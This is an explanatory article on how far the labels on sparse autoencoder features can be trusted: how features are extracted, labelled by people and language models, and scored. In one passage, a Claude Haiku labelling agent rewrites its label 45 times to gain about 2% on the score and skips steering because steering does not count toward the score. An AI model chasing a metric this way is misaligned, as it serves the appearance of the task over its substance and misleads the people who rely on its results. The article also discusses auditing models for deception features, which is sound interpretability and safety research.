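# How far the labels on learned AI features can be trusted

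## What a feature label is and what it claims

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "Olympic athletes" or "deception", of one component of a language model's internal activity. Labels are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by studying its internal parts. Since about 2023, researchers have used small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to divide a model's activity into thousands or millions of components, which they call features. There are too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels and people write the rest.

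Many researchers look features up on Neuronpedia, a free public website with a page for each feature. Feature 1681 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has two labels there. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "words related to the Star Wars franchise", and GPT-4o mini wrote "mentions of the 'Star Wars' franchise". The page also lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the feature most directly makes more likely to come next. "Kenobi" and "Awakens" are at the top, but the list also includes "Odyssey", "Adventures", "trilogy" and the trademark sign. The feature is active on only 0.026% of tokens, or roughly 800 tokens in the page's sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each.

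A feature page normally also shows activating examples, which are stretches of text on which the feature is active, with the activation strength marked on each token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes Neuronpedia's stored examples as windows of 17 tokens centred on the peak activation, so a reader sees about eight tokens on either side of the peak.

Some labels have a score, which Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide puts on a scale up to 100. A language model reads the label and predicts where the feature is active, and the score measures how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, wrote a label for feature 1681 and reported a score of 96 from GPT-4. High scores are common, with a mean displayed score of 0.845 out of 1 across 1,001 scoring runs on 500 GPT-2 features, according to *Scoring Explanations Without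 Reading Them*.

Other pages give readers much less information. Feature 12869 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has three labels on Neuronpedia, each from a different language model and none with a score. One label is "academic and professional actions related to analysis and research", another is "Tokens following common verbs", and the third is a list that begins with "design, making money". It is hard to see how all three could describe the same feature well.

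### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers that each change it. The list for a given token at a given layer is the model's activation at that point. In GPT-2 Small, each list has 768 numbers.

Researchers first tried to interpret the model's individual neurons. A neuron or feature is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron active on pictures of both cats and cars. A short label describes such a neuron poorly. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, perhaps because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them (the superposition hypothesis).

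The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to get around this. Researchers take a finished language model, collect its activations at one layer over a large amount of text, and train a second, much simpler network to rebuild them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write its two halves as follows. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

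The decoder then tries to recover the original activation from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The two $W$ terms are tables of adjustable weights, the two $b$ terms are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation strength of one feature. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a fixed direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation strength and adds up the results.

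Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts, which He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give in its common form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, penalizes having many features active at once. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim and colleagues, and fewer than 1% of them are usually active on a given input. Newer designs replace ReLU with a threshold learned for each feature, or keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still have an encoder and a decoder.

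As a toy example, suppose that activations have two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use these directions as its rows, and let all offsets be zero. For the activation (−3, −4), the encoder computes −3, −4 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4), so a single active feature reproduces the activation exactly. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5, all from the sparsity term.

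The autoencoder reconstructs the activation (1, −2) less well. The encoder gives strengths of 1, 0 and 1, so the decoder adds (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8) to get (0.4, −0.8). The squared error is 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8, the sparsity term adds 0.2, and the loss is 2. If activations like this one were frequent, training would shift the directions to fit them better.

Training an SAE involves no words. It compares lists of numbers with other lists of numbers and produces a numbered set of directions. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, presents labelling as a separate step, in which an "autolabeler" assigns a label to each numbered position after the SAE is trained.

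Suppose the feature with direction (−0.6, −0.8) has a strength of 5 on "Kenobi", 2.5 on "Vader" and 0 on "banana". Someone who looks at those three tokens might label it "Star Wars characters", but "names from films" and "invented surnames" fit them equally well. More text, such as a sentence about Gandalf, could rule some of these out, but the SAE contains no list of correct labels to check the remaining one against. Kim and colleagues make the same point about real features, which have no ground-truth explanations, and note that different explainers (the language models that write the labels) often contradict each other about the same feature. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that the descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the model that writes them.

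Researchers differ in how cautiously they treat existing labels. He and colleagues use Neuronpedia's labels as "ground-truth" when they begin training their own explainer, but later correct the explainer with measured activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, uses Neuronpedia only as a cross-check and calls its own labels "brief interpretability anchors".

### The internal item and what it stands for

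Some of the trouble comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction among its activations, and for something outside it, such as a curve in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to two aspects of a representation that philosophers keep apart. The vehicle is the internal item that carries information, and the content is what the information is about. On the Neuronpedia page for GPT-2 Small, the vehicle is direction 1681 together with its activity, and the content, if the labels are right, is the Star Wars franchise.

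Here "feature" means a direction inside the model, and a label is a hypothesis about what that direction represents. The label can go wrong in two ways. The direction may have a regular, well-defined function in the model that the label misdescribes. Or the model may represent what the label names, but across several directions, of which the labelled one is only a part. Then someone who monitors only that feature will miss much of what they are looking for.

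Williams and colleagues also build function into the definition. A vehicle represents something only if its job is to encode information about that thing and so to drive suitable behaviour. This is a demanding condition. Activating examples show which text goes with a feature's activity, and they leave open whether the rest of the model makes any use of it. (What makes a vehicle stand for cats, say, and not for cat-shaped things is a question on which philosophers have rival theories.)

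Careful researchers know that a model's features differ from human concepts, but still find it hard to keep to that distinction. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds this in the work of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers acknowledge a sharp difference between the features they extract and the concepts people use, but their hope of learning how a model works seems to depend on the two matching.

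### Four claims that a reader can take from one label

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a feature description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence by what someone wants to conclude from it. A phrase like "mentions of the 'Star Wars' franchise" can express at least four hypotheses:

1. It describes the examples inspected. The passages that the labeller saw do mention Star Wars.
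2. It predicts activity on new inputs. The feature will be active on other mentions of Star Wars, and inactive where there are none.
3. It names what the feature does in the model. When the feature is active, later layers treat the text as being about Star Wars, and the output changes to match.
4. It names a concept that supports general inference. What holds of the feature for the cases studied so far will also hold for unfamiliar cases of the same concept.

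A label can accurately describe the examples it was based on but tell a reader little else. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, a January 2024 post exploring Neuronpedia, gives an example from GPT-2 Small. In all 20 stored examples for one feature, the activation peaked on the word "love", so GPT-4 took the feature to be about love. Manually replacing "love" with "like" reduced the activation to zero, but the feature was still active when the replacement was "hate". GPT-4 had summarised the examples correctly, but they were all much the same.

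Testing a label's predictions requires text the labeller has not seen, including text that should not activate the feature. Neuronpedia lets users enter a sentence and see how strongly a feature activates because, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the strongest examples can mislead. In a test by He and colleagues, Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Gemma-2-9B mentioned coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about HTML written to match that label produced an activation of 0. Their own label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a matching sentence produced 135.54, well above the recorded maximum of 80.589. The researchers chose this case to showcase their method, so it is weak evidence of how often labels fail, but it shows that a label can be roughly right and still far too broad to predict when a feature activates. By the standards of Lamsiyah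 and colleagues, a label based only on selected activating examples has weak support. Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples raise the support to moderate, and anything stronger requires the label to hold up against near misses and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

Even perfect prediction of when a feature is active would not establish its causal role, which is how its activity changes the model's later computation and output. To study that role, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's activation and observing how the output changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steers a feature originally labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The feature's strongest examples came only from prompts that invited introspection, and Claude models that relabelled the same material chose introspective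 reflection instead. The researchers then raised the feature's activation and asked for labels of the steered text. Independent labels now agreed word for word on a structural pattern that applied across topics. This is a qualitative result about a single feature, but it shows that examples can show when a feature is active without showing its effect.

The Star Wars feature may have a similar gap. "Odyssey", "Adventures", "trilogy" and the trademark sign would suit the titles of many franchises, so the feature's effect on the output could be broader than either label suggests. The list of tokens isn't enough to tell, because it covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, and seven more layers of GPT-2 Small process the activation before the model produces its output. Intervening on the feature would give better evidence, provided that researchers also rule out side effects of the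 intervention.

Inference beyond the tested cases matters most with labels like "deception". Suppose a feature is active on lies in a set of short stories, and raising its activation makes the model lie. An auditor will want to draw conclusions about untested kinds of deception, such as a misleading report on a software task. That is safe only if the cases people call deception are also grouped together in the model, and they may not be. Bereska and Gavves warn that a network's learned features need not match concepts that people can interpret, and may match them less as models surpass human abilities. High accuracy on more short stories would not settle the question, so the evidence has to come from cases that differ from the original ones in the ways that matter to the auditor.

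### Who relies on labels

Many users also rely on labels to find features. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and other internal directions, from older models such as GPT-2 Small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Users can run their own text through a model to see which features are active, or they can search for labels similar in meaning to their query. Someone who searches the labels for "deception" will not find a deception feature that an explainer has labelled "formal apologies".

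Researchers use labels to make sense of results that would otherwise be lists of index numbers. *Beyond the Black Box* uses a few to help readers follow its tables of measurements, and little depends on any single label. Safety auditors have more at stake, because they may be reassured about a model if they find no feature with a worrying label. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE for researchers who inspect features before work such as safety auditing. It compares labels from several explainers, along with their scores, and helps researchers decide whether the label or the feature itself is at fault.

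People who steer models choose a feature by its label, turn it up or down, and expect the output to change to match. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists steering, which requires no setup there, among the site's main tools. Steering by label assumes that the label describes what the feature causes, but the label usually comes from text on which the feature was active. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, however, that a feature may remain useful for control even after the explanation of what it does in the unaltered model has failed.

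## How people and language models write the labels

Most labels come from the same basic procedure. Software runs a language model and its SAE over a large collection of text, picks out passages where a feature is active, and marks the tokens that activate it. An explainer then reads the marked passages and describes what they have in common.

### The procedure, step by step

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this procedure, the software library Delphi, and used it on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It has five steps:

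1. Collect activations. The researchers ran each model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active.
2. Choose examples. For each feature they took 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each.
3. Mark the active tokens. They put double angle brackets around these tokens and listed the activation strengths after the passage. In one demonstration, the brackets enclose "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 on its three words.
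4. Prompt the explainer. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct received the marked passages and instructions to summarise their shared pattern briefly.
5. Keep one phrase. The last line of the response becomes the label.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

Under the prompt's instructions, the explainer need not mention uninformative examples and must not list several possible interpretations. This keeps labels short but also removes any sign of doubt. If a third of the passages don't fit the pattern, or if two readings fit equally well, the label can look just like one that fits every passage.

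A demonstration in the same prompt shows how an accidental detail can get into a label. It contains three passages with idioms, including "till the cows come home", and the sample label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". All three passages are cheerful, so with no gloomy idiom for comparison, they can't show that the feature depends on positive sentiment.

### From hand labelling to millions of labels

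Hand labelling is slow, as an exercise at Anthropic illustrates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a very small language model with a single layer and wanted to know whether features were easier to interpret than neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored both without knowing which was which. He first formed an interpretation from the activating examples and from the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely to come next. He then gave points for:

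- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (0 to 5);
- how well the tokens made more likely fitted it (0 to 3);
- a clear gap in size between the effects that fitted and those that didn't, if some didn't (0 or 1);
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3).

The maximum score is 14, because full marks for the effects leave no gap to score. Jermyn rated 412 ranges of activation strength, drawn from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, at least in a tiny model. It is weaker evidence that the interpretations were right, since one person both wrote them and judged how well they fitted.

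OpenAI had automated the labelling of neurons five months earlier. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and paid contractors to write labels for comparison. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts, out of 60,000, that most activated the neuron. OpenAI's announcement, under the same title, reports that GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4.

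The announcement also warns that these labels leave out a neuron's causal role. For example, a neuron labelled "full stops" might signal that a capital letter comes next or help count sentences.

Bricken and colleagues then applied the same idea to features, with Claude 2 as the explainer, and Paulo and colleagues made it cheap enough to label millions of them. OpenAI's method is also still in use. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists labels from a version that Johnny Lin adapted for newer models. For example, GPT-4o labeled one Gemma-2B feature "the beginning of a new text or document".

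### What the choice of examples hides

The simplest way to choose examples is to take those with the highest activation. These usually look consistent, but they are a small and unusual part of a feature's activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who compared several ways of labelling features of Gemma-2-2B, found that weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier. Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same problem with neurons, many of which seem monosemantic in their top examples but are polysemantic at weaker activations.

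Paulo and colleagues measured the effect of this choice with two tests of the finished label. In detection, a language model called the scorer uses the label to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it assesses whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. A label picked at random scores about 0.5 on both tests.

For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of strengths led to a broader label, covering buffers and cushions but also "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93, but it also makes the feature look much less like a concept, because much of what "buffer" and "Buffy" share is spelling.

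For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The top examples were about food, often leftovers, and a label describing them scored 0.89. Given examples of all strengths, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

These two cases are extremes, chosen to illustrate the problem. Across more than 500 features, the median detection score was 0.72 for labels written from top examples and 0.74 for labels written from examples spread over the activation range. Although the scores were similar, labels from top examples produced fewer false positives but were worse at identifying weak activations, so someone who uses them to monitor a model will tend to miss cases.

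Adding more examples did little to help. The median detection score was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

An explainer can also learn from text on which the feature is inactive. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples per feature: ten of the strongest, two from each of 12 lower activation ranges, five random passages, and ten in which the feature's top tokens appeared in other contexts. If a feature is active on "the" only in writing about machine learning, the last group shows the explainer "the" in other kinds of writing. Delphi's 40 examples all activate the feature, so the explainer gets no such contrast.

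The length of the examples also matters. Paulo and colleagues expected 32-token examples to be enough for most features, but not for those that depend on longer stretches of text. A labeler might need several pages, for instance, to recognize a feature that tracks whether a story's narrator is lying.

### What the corpus hides

An explainer can describe only patterns that occur in the text it receives. In the SAE with 131,000 features that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated on 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2. The figure fell to 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, so many features that seem dead do activate on other text.

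A gap in a corpus is harder to notice when the corpus contains only some of the text that activates a feature. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading such a gap can be. BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. They gave the model 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

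On the Quora questions, neuron 221 appeared to respond to questions about the meaning of songs, such as one about Eric Clapton's "Angel". On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events, including the ramming of a German bomber in 1940. On the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each set of sentences would support a confident label, but the three labels would all be different.

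The researchers then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences. They knew each set's source, but not whether its sentences were chosen using a neuron, using a random direction, or at random.

| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
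| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four sources, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons, looked just as meaningful as those for single neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit of the model.

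Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The most extreme sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region for each source. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are often neighbours and resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Finally, annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

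Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce about 1.7% in one source and almost none in all four, so the 1.9% is a small but real effect.

It is unclear how far this applies to SAE features, because the study looked at neurons and whole sentences, and SAE training is meant to find directions that respond to fewer things. Paulo and colleagues got similar detection scores with RedPajama-v2 and the Pile (0.74 and 0.76), which is somewhat reassuring. But they compared only the labels' scores, not their wording, so a feature could still get a different, high-scoring label from each corpus. The studies in Feldhus and Kopf's survey draw on sources as varied as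 web pages, chatbot conversations and physics papers, so comparing their labels directly is risky.

### Explainers that run experiments

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that tests its labels on new sentences, as a person can on Neuronpedia. They first checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was better understood by its effect on the output. Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word label for a pattern they described in 14 words. Only two were factually wrong. One of these referred to "short substrings", but the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".

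The agent can look at examples that activate the feature at different strengths, write sentences that should or should not activate it, change one element of a sentence at a time, and steer the model. In one case, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature. It wasn't, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. For another feature, Delphi's label mentioned the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified television-related nouns.

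The agent's longer investigations often went less well. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rewrote its label 45 times trying to get a 2% higher score. It rarely used steering, because what steering revealed didn't count toward the score. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so labeling a million features would cost at least $390,000.

### Explainers that read the feature's direction

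Another approach dispenses with examples when it writes a label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August, trained a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At a chosen layer, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations on part of that prompt:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

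Here $h_s$ is the activation at position $s$, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations on that part of the prompt. The constant $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets how strongly the direction is added. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes a label. Training changes only these later layers, so the direction is still added in the same activation space where the SAE learned it.

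The model still has to learn from existing labels. Meng and colleagues trained it on up to 48,000 from Neuronpedia, after another language model had removed vague and poorly supported ones. They tested it on features it had not seen in training, using a language model to judge whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. Labels from the best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features whose Neuronpedia labels met the training standard, and for 56.1% of 1,000 whose labels met a stricter one. Agreement reached 80.5% on 200 low-numbered features, which this type of SAE is designed to prioritise. Before training, the same model's labels agreed for at most 2.5% of features.

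These results show that a feature's direction carries much of the information that explainers normally get from text. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show the labels are correct, because Neuronpedia's labels come from activating examples and share that method's weaknesses. When the two labels differ, the new one can be the better one. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's label is "forever", and the token with the highest activation is consistently "forever".

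In principle, this method could label features that are never active on the available text. But the tests covered only features that already had a good label, so they provide little evidence of how well it would label the inactive ones.

### Do experts write better labels than machines?

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked experts in mechanistic interpretability to label features with Neuronpedia's tools, including prompt testing and steering. They compared the experts' labels with those of the agent and Delphi on 27 features. Their summary gives scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but these figures are not comparable. The 58% is the experts' result in detection alone, while the other two are averages over three tests. The full results, in percent, are:

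| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

On a like-for-like comparison, the experts were about 16 points behind Delphi, not 26. They had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

Nearly all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, in which a language model reads the label and applies it. The embedding test instead converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. On that test, the experts' labels scored within two points of the machines' labels. This could mean the experts' labels were about as good, or that the embedding test isn't sensitive enough to detect a difference.

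Results for individual features give stronger reasons to suspect the scorer. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and that label scored 97.5% in detection. An expert wrote that the feature was active on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and that label scored 59%. Someone applying either label literally would pick out every passage containing "so far", and the expert's two extra phrases are too rare to cause many false alarms. The difference is hard to explain unless the scorer mishandled the longer label. An expert's label for another feature had held up in manual testing but scored 30.5%, when even a useless label should score about 50%.

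Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer penalises qualities they had asked the experts for: attention to edge cases, precise limits and a description of effects on the output. For a feature that anticipates words related to applications, an expert's label described that effect and scored 55% in detection, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. The set-up may also be biased, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the machine labels and scored all the labels.

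An earlier comparison suggests that labels don't score worse simply because people wrote them. Paulo and colleagues scored human labels for 100 features and found a median of 0.74 in detection, the same as for Llama 3.1 70B and just below Claude's 0.75. In simulation, where the scorer predicts the activation on each token, the human labels did better than either model's (0.36 against 0.29 and 0.30). The most likely explanation for both studies' results is that detection and fuzzing favour short labels that work as simple matching rules, whoever writes them. Language models tend to write such labels, while experts who have investigated a feature carefully often add qualifications.

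Parkhamchuk and Payne offer another explanation, for which they claim only weak evidence: many features may have no accurate one-sentence description, which would limit any label's score. The best score for each feature fell as its activity spread over more tokens, from an average of 91.6% for the five most concentrated features to 76.7% for the five most diffuse. But this can't explain the experts' results, because they averaged 70.0% on the five most concentrated features, which should be the easiest to describe, while the agent averaged 91.6%.

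The researchers also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies on each feature and kept the highest-scoring label. The script outperformed both Delphi and the agent.

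## How labels are scored

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test how well a scorer can predict a feature's activity from its label. The scorer makes a different kind of prediction in each test, so a label can do well on one and badly on another. Intervention scoring is based on how the model's output changes when researchers alter the feature's activity.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* calculates over all tokens in all passages together:

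$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. A useless label scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose a feature's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. Both lists average 1.67. The sum on top of the fraction is 63.3 and the two sums underneath are 51.3 and 83.3, so the score is 63.3 / √(51.3 × 83.3), or about 0.97, even though the label missed the weaker use entirely. Strong activations dominate the score, so a label that led the scorer to predict only the weaker use (0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0) would have scored 0.05.

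False alarms can also lower the score sharply. If the scorer predicted 10 on the last token too, the score would fall from 0.97 to 0.56. But the test text often contains nothing that would trigger a false alarm. Researchers usually run simulation on a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones, because random text alone would rarely activate it.

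EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a scorer that marked every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation because few random passages would contain "stop" in another context.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scoring metrics detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They took correct labels and either narrowed them, by randomly dropping half the cases they covered, or broadened them. A sound metric should give the altered label a lower score. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests. Pearson correlation was one of the five, but it failed when they calculated it on a top-and-random sample.

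### Detection and fuzzing

Most SAE features are inactive on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should above all separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In detection, the scorer reads the label and five unmarked passages at a time, and answers yes or no for each. The usual summary is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{hit rate} + \text{correct-rejection rate})$$

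The hit rate is the share of activating passages that get a yes, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of non-activating passages that get a no. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, which matters when the groups differ in size. With 20 activating passages and five others, as in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, a scorer that always output yes would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

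EleutherAI's "stop" feature makes a convenient small example. Take ten activating passages, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten non-activating passages. Suppose the scorer applies each label literally. The result depends on whether any of the non-activating passages contain "stop":

| Label | Hit rate | Balanced accuracy, no "stop" in the non-activating passages | Balanced accuracy, "stop" in six of them |
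|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 10/10 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0 | (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 6/10 | (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 | (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 |

The broad label gets a perfect score on easy passages but does worse than the narrow label on harder ones. Paulo and colleagues drew their non-activating passages at random and acknowledge that such passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context.

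In fuzzing, the answer is yes only if every marked token fits the label. Activating passages have marks on tokens where the feature is active, and the other passages have marks on arbitrary tokens.

The scorer also has to decide how literally to take a label. Paulo and colleagues give their scorer demonstrations that include the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection demonstration, a passage naming a tackle and a guard counts as a match but one naming a defensive end does not, even though none of these players is a tight end. A person could reasonably have judged either passage the other way.

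Detection scores depend more on the kind of passage a label describes, and fuzzing scores more on the kind of token. The label for one Gemma 2 9B feature, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 in fuzzing because the scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the description. It scored only 0.43 in detection because such verbs occur in most passages, so the label gives little indication of which passages activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of the address activated the feature.

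Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the labels. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described particular passages. Fuzzing agreed best with their ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. None of these figures is high enough to establish the quality of an individual label, and the researchers recommend using more than one test.

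Detection and fuzzing have become popular mainly because they cost less than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing. The cheapest form of simulation costs $3,600, and it requires token probabilities that the providers of the leading closed models don't release. Without them, the scorer has to predict one token at a time, which costs $18,700.

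### Scoring a label by what the feature changes

Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, starts with a different kind of label. The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers raise the feature's activation, and describes what they have in common. To score the label, the researchers let the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature raised. A scorer then estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation:

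$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

The label is $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and continuations. If the scorer gives the label "numbers" a probability of 0.08 after the altered text and 0.02 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. If the label fits both texts equally well, the prompt contributes 0.

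A strong enough intervention can make a model produce the same few words regardless of the prompt, which would make almost any feature easy to describe. So Paulo and colleagues compare features only at a fixed intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

OpenAI's researchers had proposed a related test for neurons in 2023, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions and let GPT-2 XL continue its computation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the score as

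$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output when predictions replace the activations}}{\text{change in output when the neuron's average replaces them}}$$

A label scores 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions are no better than always using the neuron's average. This score is closer to what a user of labels wants to know, but it takes a lot of computation. The researchers found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute and mostly used that instead.

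### Why a low score is ambiguous

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI's original simulation scores averaged only 0.15 over GPT-2 XL's neurons. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern single neurons in a 2019 model. They leave open whether the labels were bad or the neurons had nothing that a short label could describe, and the same question applies to SAE features.

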